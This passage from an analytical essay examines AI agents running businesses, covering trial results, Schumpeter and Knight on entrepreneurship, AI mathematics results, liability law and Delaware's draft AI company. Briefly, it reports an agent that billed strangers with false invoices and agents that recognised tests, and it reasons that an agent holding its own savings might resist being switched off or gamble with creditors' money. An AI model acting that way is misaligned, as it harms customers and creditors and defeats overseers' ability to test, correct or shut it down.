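All the sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something. Faisal puts the typical rate for businesses run by people at about 4 per cent. Fable's 11 sales imply roughly 650 clicks, which at 4 per cent would have produced about 26 sales worth $1,640. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, Fable's combined loss on five businesses would have been under $100 instead of $1,013, a small loss for businesses three days old.

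The 4 per cent figure is the closest thing to a human baseline in any of the real trials, but it is a poor one because it presumably includes established firms with known names and customer reviews. Nobody gave fifteen people $1,000 and the same rules and 77 hours. If someone had, most of those people might also have sold nothing.

### Whose choices and whose losses

| Trial | Who chose the line of business | Who supplied the money | Where people stepped in | Who took the loss | Did it make a profit? |
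|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Filling the shelves | Anthropic and Andon Labs | No |
| Project Vend, second phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Filling the shelves, setting procedures | Anthropic and Andon Labs | In most weeks |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Working in the shop | Andon Labs | Not established |
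| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Working in the café | Andon Labs | Not by November 2026 |
| Skyfall's three firms | The firms' earlier founders | Skyfall | Not established | Skyfall bears any loss | Not established |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | The agents | Bottleneck Labs | Cancelling the invoices, closing accounts | Bottleneck Labs | No |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | The agents | Andon Labs | Some tasks that agents passed on | Andon Labs | No |

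No agent in the table supplied capital or had any to lose. In each case, the capital came from a company that makes or tests AI, which bore the risk of losing it. These companies are unusual investors because an amusing failure can still bring them publicity, and they decide which trials to announce. None of the trials was set up to test who is legally responsible for false invoices.

The agents' freedom also varied more than the headlines suggest. Luna and Mona started with their type of business already chosen. The agents in the last two rows chose their own products and customers but had only about three days, which ruled out anything that takes a month to build. No trial has yet given an agent a free choice of business, a budget like the pharmacist's, and enough time to use it.

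### Failures of judgment, memory and execution

When AI agents lose money running a business, the most common causes are forgotten orders, a poor location, weak demand and manipulation by customers. These problems call for different remedies, but observers tend to treat every loss as proof that the agent lacks judgment.

An agent that knows it will need bread on Friday but forgets to order it has made a memory error, though its judgment was correct. A reminder or a stock-control program would prevent this, and the best Vending-Bench models use tools steadily, which suggests that newer agents forget less often. Ordering too many tomatoes may be an arithmetic error if the agent had past sales to calculate from, or an error of judgment if it did not.

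Choosing a shop's location is entrepreneurial judgment in the full sense, because a lease is expensive and a business can try each street only once. If the owner picked the premises, that judgment was the owner's, and the agent isn't to blame for how many people walk past, though it can still misjudge what they want.

Weak demand is the hardest problem to diagnose. Fable's funeral programmes might have sold badly because few people want them, because the adverts reached the wrong people, or because grieving families did not trust a two-day-old website. The first would be an error of judgment about the product and the second an error of execution. The third may be nobody's error, since every new firm starts without a reputation. Two sales are too few to tell which explanation is right.

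Falling for manipulation is partly bad judgment about people, but one rule against selling below cost could have prevented most of Claudius's losses to its customers. The judgment Foss has in mind concerns decisions that rules can't settle, so a failure that a simple rule would prevent doesn't show a lack of it. A chatbot's habit of pleasing its users can also ruin a business. Opus 4.8's trust in fraudulent suppliers is a more serious failure of judgment, because no fixed rule identifies every fraud.

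Better memory would not have helped with the remaining failures, a smaller group that do seem to be failures of judgment. Claudius ignored a customer who offered more than six times the cost of a drink. Qwen 3.7 Max left most of its capital idle in a market full of opportunities. Astra had hardly any evidence for its decision not to trade, and the agent that billed strangers chose a plan that could only end in refunds or prosecution.

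### A trial that separates deciding from doing

To measure the two kinds of failure, researchers could vary who makes the decisions and who carries them out. They might recruit 200 similar shops and randomly assign them to four groups of fifty. In two groups, an experienced manager would choose the stock, prices and promotions, and in the other two an agent would. In each pair, people would carry out the decisions in one group and agents in the other. Everyone would have the same budget and sales data. The figures below are invented examples of the average monthly profit per shop.

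| | People carry out the decisions | Agents carry out the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A manager decides | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| An agent decides | $1,500 | −$2,000 |

Handing execution to agents costs $3,000 or $3,500 here, depending on who decides, while handing over the decisions costs only $500 or $1,000. When agents do both, as in the bottom right-hand corner, nearly all the loss would come from orders they forgot or placed wrongly. Most of the real trials have shown only that corner, and an observer who saw nothing else would probably conclude that the agent had poor business judgment. If bad decisions caused most of the loss instead, better software for reminders and stock control would be a waste of money.

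Researchers could run a cheaper version in simulation. Pan and colleagues' arena lets them save the state of a business at any moment and restart it with a different model or decision. They could stop an agent's shop the day before a large purchase, let fifty human traders and fifty agents each decide what to buy from that point, and have the same program carry out every decision. This would add the human comparison that the arena lacks.

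Neither design tests whether an agent can choose a business. To test that, Andon Labs' latest trial would need to last a year instead of 77 hours, include a matched group of human founders who get the same money and follow the same rules, and count the cost of the models in the accounts. It would also need many more than five businesses per model. If one new business in twenty succeeds, a model as good as the founders has a 77 per cent chance of no success in five attempts.

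## Whether AI produces new combinations or variations on known ones

Among AI agents that chose their own business, the best-selling products were funeral programmes and energy-code reports. Both came from existing trades, so they were hardly new combinations in Schumpeter's sense. For much of his career, Schumpeter thought the people who carry out new combinations were becoming obsolete, because organisations would learn to do the same work without them.

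### Schumpeter's forecast

Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that innovation was "being reduced to routine". Teams of trained specialists would turn out whatever a firm required and calculate what earlier founders had to imagine. He compared the entrepreneur with the military commander, whose personal importance had already shrunk. Langlois (2026) points out that Schumpeter had made the same argument, including the comparison with the commander, when he revised *The Theory of Economic Development* in 1926. The idea therefore didn't come from watching American corporations in the 1930s, though many later writers assumed it did.

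Schumpeter expected a social class to disappear, but he did not expect growth to suffer. Sobel and Clemens (2022) explain in *The Essential Joseph Schumpeter* that small merchants and their employees felt they had a direct stake in private property, while the managers and shareholders of large firms would have no such attachment. People would also stop noticing who was responsible for progress. Schumpeter thought private business would lose its political protection once nobody admired entrepreneurs, and that socialism would follow.

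Corporate research only partly confirmed his view. Langlois grants that company laboratories have produced many important ideas and even a few innovations, but denies that innovation became routine. Xerox, for example, built a personal computer with windows and a mouse at its research centre in 1973, but Apple turned the idea into a lasting business a decade later.

Langlois thinks Schumpeter confused scientific knowledge with rough practical knowledge of a particular place and time. Science sometimes replaces custom. In Schumpeter's example, doctors did almost nothing to isolate people with measles or smallpox until they understood infection. But a firm can't use science to work out what care homes will want next year. That takes practical knowledge, which Langlois argues people need even to see which existing technologies they could recombine.

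This is a good objection to the laboratories of 1942 but a weaker one to AI. An LLM learns from repair manuals, trade forums and customers' complaints as well as from science, and an agent can read a particular care home's invoices and emails. AI therefore has access to a lot of the practical knowledge Langlois has in mind, though only the part that somebody wrote down.

### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

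Most experiments on novelty ask people and an LLM for ideas on the same topic, then have experts rate them without knowing who wrote them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this with more than 100 researchers in language technology. On average, the reviewers gave the LLM's ideas about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.8.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three authors, tested whether the LLM's lead would last once the ideas were carried out. They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers scored the papers blind. Scores for the LLM's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, and the LLM's lead disappeared.

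Even the novelty scores fell further, which is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is. Perhaps a vague proposal in unfamiliar words looks new until someone has to turn it into an experiment. The result is a reason for caution about any study that only rates ideas on paper, as most studies of product ideas do.

The LLM in those experiments dates from 2024. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked that paper's authors to review what the agent produced. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments.

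| What the authors marked | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both marks mean a clear rejection, but originality wasn't the main problem. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided the ideas had failed, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research, whereas the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel when their wings performed poorly. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

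Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. Together with the 2025 experiment, this suggests that the models were better at coming up with new ideas than at finding out whether those ideas were any good.

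Studies of products report better results for AI, though most of them test people who use it rather than AI alone. Lu and colleagues describe a field experiment on product innovation by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in which one person with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two people without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed solutions that balanced the two. This is quite literally recombination, and it would have helped the pharmacist, who knew care homes but presumably had to learn about motors.

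### When every founder gets the same idea

An idea can be new to the person who receives it even if thousands of others have received it too. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues had an LLM generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were not near-duplicates. If 1,000 founders each took one of those 200 at random, each idea would go to five founders on average, and competition would remove much of the profit.

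Something like this may already have happened on Product Hunt. Cheng and Gao (2026), reviewed by Lu and colleagues, analysed 291,314 launches and found that the share of distinctive ones fell from 25 to 16 per cent after ChatGPT came out. The share fell most in categories where generative AI could most easily help people think of ideas.

The number of distinctive products can rise even when their share falls. If there were 1,000 launches a month before ChatGPT and 2,000 after it, the number of distinctive launches would have risen from 250 to 320. It would have fallen only if total launches grew by less than about 56 per cent. The share may also have fallen because many founders were building on the same new technology, which would have made their products alike even if people had thought of every one unaided.

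Creative destruction also depends on a few extreme cases, which averages barely reflect. Even before ChatGPT, most launches resembled something else. Hunt and Kurdoglu (2025) make the more worrying argument that generative AI filters out anomalous ideas and steers entrepreneurs towards similar opportunities. If they are right, the most unusual launches should have become rarer or less unusual. Researchers could check this by looking only at the most distinctive 1 per cent of launches in each year.

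### New results in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can find something nobody knew comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the 372 and solve special cases of another 27 per cent. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

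Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples, and djbinder found that counterexamples make up a slightly smaller share of AI results than of human results on the leading problems. This suggests that the models did not get most of their results by trying millions of cases until they found an exception to a general claim, which computers have long been good at.

Much of the work combines known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use a favourite technique of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He calls the solutions deeply creative. Another of the papers, which made the largest advance on the Riemann hypothesis before the full proof, describes its contribution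 as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also introduces a new technique.

These results can still count as new combinations, because Schumpeter's term allows every ingredient to be old. The pharmacist's machine also consists of parts that other people invented. The results are evidence against the idea that an LLM can only produce what is typical of existing writing. Nobody had written these proofs before, and in some cases the leading experts had not expected a proof for decades.

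### Checking a proof and checking a market

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result of the check doesn't depend on customers or on whether anyone finds the proof interesting, and later events can't change it. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean. Mathematicians quickly found errors among the rest, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

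When results are cheap to check, failed attempts cost little. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of an average result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or at most about $17,000 for each of the 234 or so problems fully solved. The pharmacist's launch costs $400,000, so 4,000 such launches would cost $1.6 billion. A method that fails nineteen times out of twenty is excellent for mathematics, but few investors would accept it for launches of that size.

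She would also have to wait a year or more for each result, which, unlike a theorem, could go out of date. Interviews like those Listen's agent conducts are quicker, but they don't show what people will buy.

The two cases also differ in whether the problem was already known. Mathematicians had already stated their problems and agreed that they mattered, but nobody had asked how to stop care homes throwing medicine away, so the pharmacist had to find the question herself. Schumpeter called technological possibilities "an uncharted sea". A farmer can survey the land and plough the best plots first, but nobody can rank inventions that don't exist yet, and the next one may be worth more than all those before it. Solving a third of the 100 most-discussed mathematical problems in six months shows that AI is very good at solving problems people have already identified, but it is weaker evidence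 that AI can find new problems worth solving.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Its main evidence is the two rejected papers, which come from a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to lead. The rejections support the claim that there is a gap, but they don't show that it is growing, because that would require measuring AI's performance on open-ended tasks at least twice.

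Business also falls partly on each side of the gap. A firm's profit is a number, unlike the quality of a research paper, but it arrives late, is expensive to observe and depends partly on luck. Faster and cheaper tests might therefore help AI in business even if it remained poor at judging research. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a similar approach to medicine. If AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would ask how to speed up the trials, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. That seems more promising for drugs than for markets, where rivals react to each launch.

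### Carrying an invention through

Even a correct and original result may have no practical use yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects people who understood the ideas in them would find some. Somebody would still have to turn those uses into products.

Schumpeter distinguished this work from invention. According to Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter*, he believed innovation takes just as much skill and daring as invention. He thought it was harder in some ways, because an inventor can work alone but an innovator meets resistance. People may refuse to finance or buy a new thing, and some have physically attacked those who tried to make it. By 1942 he thought customers had almost stopped resisting new products, but he expected the firms that stood to lose from them to keep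 resisting.

The pharmacist would face this kind of resistance from the firms that make monthly packs. They might offer homes a discount for signing a three-year contract, or tell inspectors that the machine is unsafe. An AI agent could handle part of the response by writing to every home, answering each objection and revising the offer. The experiments on founders' stories suggest that an LLM can do this persuasively.

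Persistence may be harder for AI systems. The research agents gave up their boldest aims within hours, although they had days and most of their money left. A founder who gave up bold aims after the first ten refusals would end up selling something safe and ordinary. This comparison is only suggestive, because no rival was trying to stop the research agents. The trials of AI-run businesses add little evidence. Make Me a Million-Bench, for example, did not let agents approach strangers, so they avoided most refusals but also lacked the usual way of overcoming them.

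### Entrants and established firms

None of the agents in those trials took a noticeable amount of business from an established firm. They had little chance to, since most had small budgets and little time.

AI might still help new firms run by people. If one person with AI can do the work of two, a founder needs less money to start. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 47 per cent of people who founded businesses in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share in 2023. But established firms can buy the same models, and they also have customers, sales records and money for advertising. If AI makes new ventures more alike, that probably favours established firms too, because a startup with nothing distinctive is easier to copy or ignore.

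Counts of founders who use AI can't show which effect is larger. Economists would need to know which firms are losing sales to which. They could compare how the share of sales going to firms less than five years old has changed since 2022 in industries that use AI heavily and in those that hardly use it. If young firms gained share mainly in the industries that use AI heavily, that would suggest AI helps new firms. The comparison would have to leave out companies that sell AI, since their growth reflects demand for a new product rather than an advantage from using it.

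### What would count as creative destruction by an AI

Chatbots have already taken customers from companies that sold homework help. This is creative destruction, but the AI was the new product, and the entrepreneurs were the people who founded the chatbot companies and decided to sell chatbots. The cases below differ in what the AI contributed, and all but the first are hypothetical.

| Case | Who found the new combination | Who carried it through | Creative destruction by an AI? |
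|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot takes customers from homework-help companies | People | People | No |
| An agent sells the same snacks as the shop next door, but cheaper | Nobody | The agent | No, because nothing is new |
| A model designs a drug, and a company's managers bring it to market | The model | People | No, though the model invented something |
| The pharmacist gives an agent her design, and it takes over the market for monthly packs | The pharmacist | The agent | In part |
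| An agent told only to make a profit devises the machine and takes over that market | The agent | The agent | Yes |

Observers could tell the last case from the others only if they had the agent's records from the beginning, showing when it first noticed the waste and who chose each change of plan. People could build the machines, visit the homes and supply all the money without ruling out that case, since human entrepreneurs also rely on staff and lenders.

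The makers of monthly packs would also have to lose business for a lasting reason. Suppose they supply 900 of a region's 1,000 homes when the agent launches and 500 two years later. If the agent charges a rent that covers the cost of the machines, the staff and the AI model, its new combination has displaced theirs. If an AI company is paying half the bills to gain publicity, the 400 homes may have switched only because of the subsidy, and nobody will know whether they did until the payments stop.

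## Who bears the loss when an AI decides

In the real trials of AI-run businesses, companies that make or test AI supplied the money and bore the losses. Knight thought every business faces losses that no insurer will cover, and that profit goes to whoever bears them. An AI agent that bore its own losses would therefore be an entrepreneur in a sense that the agents in those trials were not.

### What insurance leaves over

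The champagne producer had thousands of bottles, so it could budget for the ones that burst. A café has only one building, so it insures against fire. Knight describes insurance as a way to exchange a large possible loss for a small certain charge. The café's competitors can buy the same policy, so the premium becomes an ordinary cost, like flour. Profit comes only from bearing the risk of losses that can't be budgeted for or insured, and those losses fall on the residual claimant.

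Knight concluded that uniqueness alone does not prevent a loss from being insured, though his definition of uncertainty might suggest otherwise. He knew that underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, with hardly any records to go on. Competent underwriters who took on many such contracts tended to cover their losses, because their good guesses offset their bad ones. Another reason business decisions are hard to insure is moral hazard, which means that the outcome depends on what the insured person does, and an insurer can't easily observe or control that.

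LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that Knight accepted that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. In their reading, he used uncertainty to mean situations where insurance markets collapse because of moral hazard or because the people with the worst prospects buy the most insurance. Barzel (1987), in *Knight's 'Moral Hazard' Theory of Organization*, finds a second, largely overlooked theory of the firm in Knight's book, centred on moral hazard. The text supports both readings, but Knight also wrote that business decisions are uninsurable because nobody can classify them. He seems to have accepted both explanations for why insurance fails.

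An example shows how moral hazard can destroy a market. A venture costs $100,000 and brings in $200,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The owner can raise its chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent by working every evening, which she would do for no less than $30,000. Without insurance, the extra work brings in $40,000 on average, so she does it. An insurer then offers to refund her $100,000 if the venture fails. Failure now costs her only half as much, so the extra work is worth only $20,000 to her and she stops. The chance of failure rises from 20 to 40 per cent, so the insurer has to charge at least $40,000 to break even. If she cares only about her average return, she will pay at most $30,000, so they can't agree on a price.

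There is no obvious reason for an AI agent to perform worse when someone else will cover the loss. An insurer could also require a particular model, read its records, and test it on a thousand simulated ventures before quoting a price. On LeRoy and Singell's reading of Knight, that would remove some of the uncertainty itself. But the owner still writes the instructions, and an insured owner could tell the agent to gamble. Many losses might also occur at once. Knight pointed out that fires spread, and thousands of firms using the same model could similarly make the same mistake in the same week. AI could make some business failures insurable for the first time, but owners would then stop earning a profit for bearing that uncertainty.

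### A failed venture under different owners

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into a venture and lets an AI agent decide how to spend it. The agent spends it all and also orders $60,000 of goods, which it expects to pay for out of sales. Nobody buys anything, the goods turn out to be worthless, and the total loss is $160,000.

If the investor is the sole owner, she loses the $100,000 and has to pay the suppliers from her savings. If she owns the venture through a limited company, her loss stops at $100,000 and the suppliers go unpaid. Knight noted that limited liability by itself only moves losses from owners to creditors, who should then be less willing to give credit.

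Now suppose the law lets the agent own property, and the investor lends it the $100,000. If it has no other money, neither she nor the suppliers get anything back. If it has saved $60,000 from earlier ventures, they share that in proportion to what it owes them.

| Who owns the venture | Investor loses | Suppliers lose | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor, as sole owner | $160,000 | $0 | $0 |
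| The investor's limited company | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| An agent with no savings | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| An agent with $60,000 saved | $62,500 | $37,500 | $60,000 |

An AI agent's right to own property does not change who bears the losses if the agent has no money. It can even leave the investor worse off, because she takes the same loss as a company's owner would but receives only interest if the venture succeeds.

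Knight held that only someone with wealth, or with the capacity to produce it in the future, can really bear uncertainty for other people. A founder without savings can promise part of her future wages. An AI agent could promise its future earnings, but the company that controls its computers can switch it off or replace it, so a careful lender would want that company's promise as well.

### Choosing who will decide

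In the first two cases, the agent makes the decisions and the investor bears the losses. Large corporations already divide these roles between salaried managers and shareholders. Knight called this separation "illusory", arguing that control consists mostly of choosing someone else to exercise it. A foreman answers for the workers he assigns, a superintendent answers for the foreman, and so on up to the owners. Even a manager with full discretion does a routine job in Knight's sense, because other people have judged his abilities and pay him a salary to do his best. The crucial decision was to appoint him, and the people who made it bear the consequences.

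This reply carries over to AI as far as responsibility goes. An investor who chooses an AI agent has made the decision Knight cared about, however little she understands the business. Knight thought the nearest thing to a pure entrepreneur would be someone who borrowed all the money for a business, hired a manager and gave him complete freedom to run it. An AI agent could take the manager's place. Knight also thought that a business has only one end, making money, and that everyone inside it decides only about means. So, unlike Klein, he did not think that owners are special because they choose the ends.

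Knight's account of how people choose a manager is harder to apply to AI agents. He thought people rely mainly on an intuitive sense of personality, which he compared to reading thoughts in the lines of a face, and only a little on evidence from similar work. Investors can't read an agent's face, and its confident emails are poor evidence because a model can learn to write confidently without learning to judge well. An investor can test an agent much more thoroughly than a job applicant, for example by having it remake hundreds of past decisions. But agents sometimes recognise tests, as one did in the vending simulation, and developers replace models so often that a good record may belong to a version the investor can no longer use. Knight believed that delegation works because people know one another's abilities better than they know the facts of a business, but nobody has shown that they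 know AI agents' abilities better than those facts.

If such tests became reliable and public, an owner would earn little for choosing an agent well, and she would be uncertain only about whether to enter the business.

In practice, people who bear the losses also tend to want a say in the decisions. Knight observed that even lenders, whose contracts promise them a fixed return, often insist on a say in how a firm is run. Owners are keeping similar control over AI. In its press release for the agent Steve, Skyfall AI gives the example of an owner who lets it issue refunds of up to $30 on its own but has to approve larger ones. An owner could give up that control, but she is less likely to do so the more she has at stake.

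### What an agent could lose

If the law let an agent keep savings, the agent might lose the money it needs to keep running. At a computing cost of $50 a day, $60,000 would last 1,200 days. An agent that had learned to keep itself running would have a reason to be careful with that money. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, which is a large risk to accept in return for careful spending.

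Bankruptcy could also frustrate an agent's goal. An agent trying to put a packing machine in every care home can't continue without money, whether or not it minds failing. But its owner could give the same goal to another copy of the model, which might do just as well, so it is hard to say what the bankrupt copy lost. Many current agents have neither kind of stake, because somebody else pays for the computing and the same model goes on to other tasks after the venture fails.

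Economic theory requires the residual claimant's capital to absorb any shortfall, so that other people get what the business promised them. The claimant doesn't have to feel the loss, and companies fill this role without having feelings. In the theory, the prospect of loss also makes whoever decides more careful. In people this works partly through fear and regret, but training could make an agent avoid losses without either. Whether the agent feels the loss matters more to the moral question of whether the agent itself has been harmed.

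However, having its own balance can make an agent reckless. Suppose it has $10,000 left and owes its suppliers $60,000. It could spend the $10,000 on a promotion with a one in ten chance of bringing in $80,000. The promotion returns $8,000 on average, which is less than it costs. But if the agent stops trading, the suppliers take the whole $10,000 and it keeps nothing. If the promotion works, it can pay them in full and keep $20,000. An agent that seeks only to increase its own balance will therefore gamble, and the amount the suppliers can expect falls from $10,000 to $6,000. Human owners of limited companies have the same incentive, but they usually have reputations and other property to protect.

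### Who is liable for an agent's contracts

An AI agent can't currently own property. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. It reasoned in part that a copyright belongs first to the work's author, and a machine can't own anything.

Software can still make contracts for people and firms. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The contract normally binds the person or firm using the program. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

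In the example, the suppliers would claim their $60,000 from the investor or her company. Their claim would be weaker if the agent had ignored her spending limit, and a court would probably ask whether they had good reason to think she had allowed the order. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law can't fully deal with AI agents, and that there must also be ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and make sure there is money to pay for it.

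A legislature could seek that money from the companies that build the models. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Delaware's proposal instead relies on the capital of the company that the agent would manage.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

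Delaware's company law matters well beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (BillSponsor, 2025), which the governor signed on 23 July 2025, ordered officials to design a supervised trial for AI agents. The resulting draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the legislature.

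The agent would run an AIC but not set it up or own it. Each AIC has a single member, who files the papers, supplies the capital and is entitled to the profits. During the trial, the member must be a Delaware company or similar entity, with a named person to represent it, so human involvement could be very small. The agent signs contracts for the AIC and must record all its own actions.

The member also has to file a "reasonably detailed" description of the business, and a court can dissolve an AIC that operates outside that description. An agent told only to make a profit would be unlikely to qualify. The trial would last 30 months and each test at most 24, which is shorter than Andon Market's lease.

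The most disputed part is that the member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. It is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or allows business it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found this protection too generous and poorly justified. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation.

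The draft may expose owners to more loss than its critics suggest. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets. The member has to keep adding money to maintain this margin, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and the failed venture was an AIC with no assets and $60,000 of debt. On a literal reading, the member has to add just over $110,000. The suppliers get their $60,000 and the member eventually gets the rest back. The member's total loss is then $160,000, the same as a sole owner's. A court might reject this reading, because it would leave the member with very little protection against ordinary debts. Since the member is itself a company, the people behind it would still usually lose only what they had put into it.

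The suppliers could have a different problem if the agent had ordered something unrelated to the business, because an AIC has power to act only within its stated purpose and the draft treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in its public filings. A caterer who delivers 10,000 sandwiches to an AIC formed to rent out packing machines might find it hard to collect payment. The draft is more helpful to people who accuse an AIC of deceiving them. It presumes that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions and knew anything it could work out from its training, so they would not have to prove what went on inside the model. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, asks whether the agent's activity log could become the evidence that defeats the member's protection. If the log showed fraud, that would be an advantage of keeping it.

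Outsiders would find it hard to judge how the trial was going because companies' reports to the regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, although the supervising committee would have to publish a final report. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the case for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the plan, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State, who would chair the committee. Stan (2026) raises the conflict of interest in *Delaware AIC*. The state also has money at stake, because company taxes and fees already bring it more than $2 billion a year.

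### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) that software can already have its own company without any new law. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a given program decides, and then withdraws. If the company survives, it can own property and make contracts with no human member. Bayern adds in *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) that the program need not be intelligent.

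Critics can answer that many state laws dissolve an LLC soon after its last member leaves. The Delaware draft would dissolve an AIC immediately in that case. GovTech reported that Patibanda-Sanchez also doubted that an AI agent could start an LLC under the state's current rules, because they contain too many "human touches".

Bayern replies on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019) that one cooperative human is enough. That person could remain a member but promise by contract never to change the operating agreement. Their membership would satisfy the law, but the program would make the decisions. This arrangement is harder to dismiss than a company with no members, although a court might refuse to enforce the promise. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects the idea that judges would block these companies merely because they are unfamiliar or frightening. But his method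 gives a program control of a company without giving it any money. Unless somebody funds the company or it earns a surplus, its creditors are in the same position as those of an agent with no savings.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, would go further and let AI agents own and run a company without requiring a human shareholder or director. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* describes his proposal for this "non-human corporation", published in the *Financial Times*.

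Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving an AI agent a legal identity gives people a definite party to sue, and that without such an identity, AI businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. But a claim against a company with no money is worth nothing. A minimum capital requirement helps with ordinary bills, but the amount could be far too small if an agent caused an accident that injured hundreds of people.

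Agents are also hard to punish. A court can fine or dissolve an agent's company, but it can't imprison the agent, and the same model could be running a new company the next day. Delaware's committee could refuse to admit the new company to the trial program. A state that allowed such companies freely would need another way to keep the model from starting over.

Legal identity may also be unnecessary. An ordinary company can already own a shop's stock, sign its contracts and answer lawsuits while an agent makes the daily decisions. An AIC would add disclosures and an activity log, but Delaware could require both from any company that lets an agent trade, without giving the company's owner extra protection.

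## What the remaining human roles mean for disempowerment

If most companies left their daily decisions to AI agents, people could still own the economy but have little part in running it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state one delegated decision at a time, without any AI system trying to seize power.

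### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People influence these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without them. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order.

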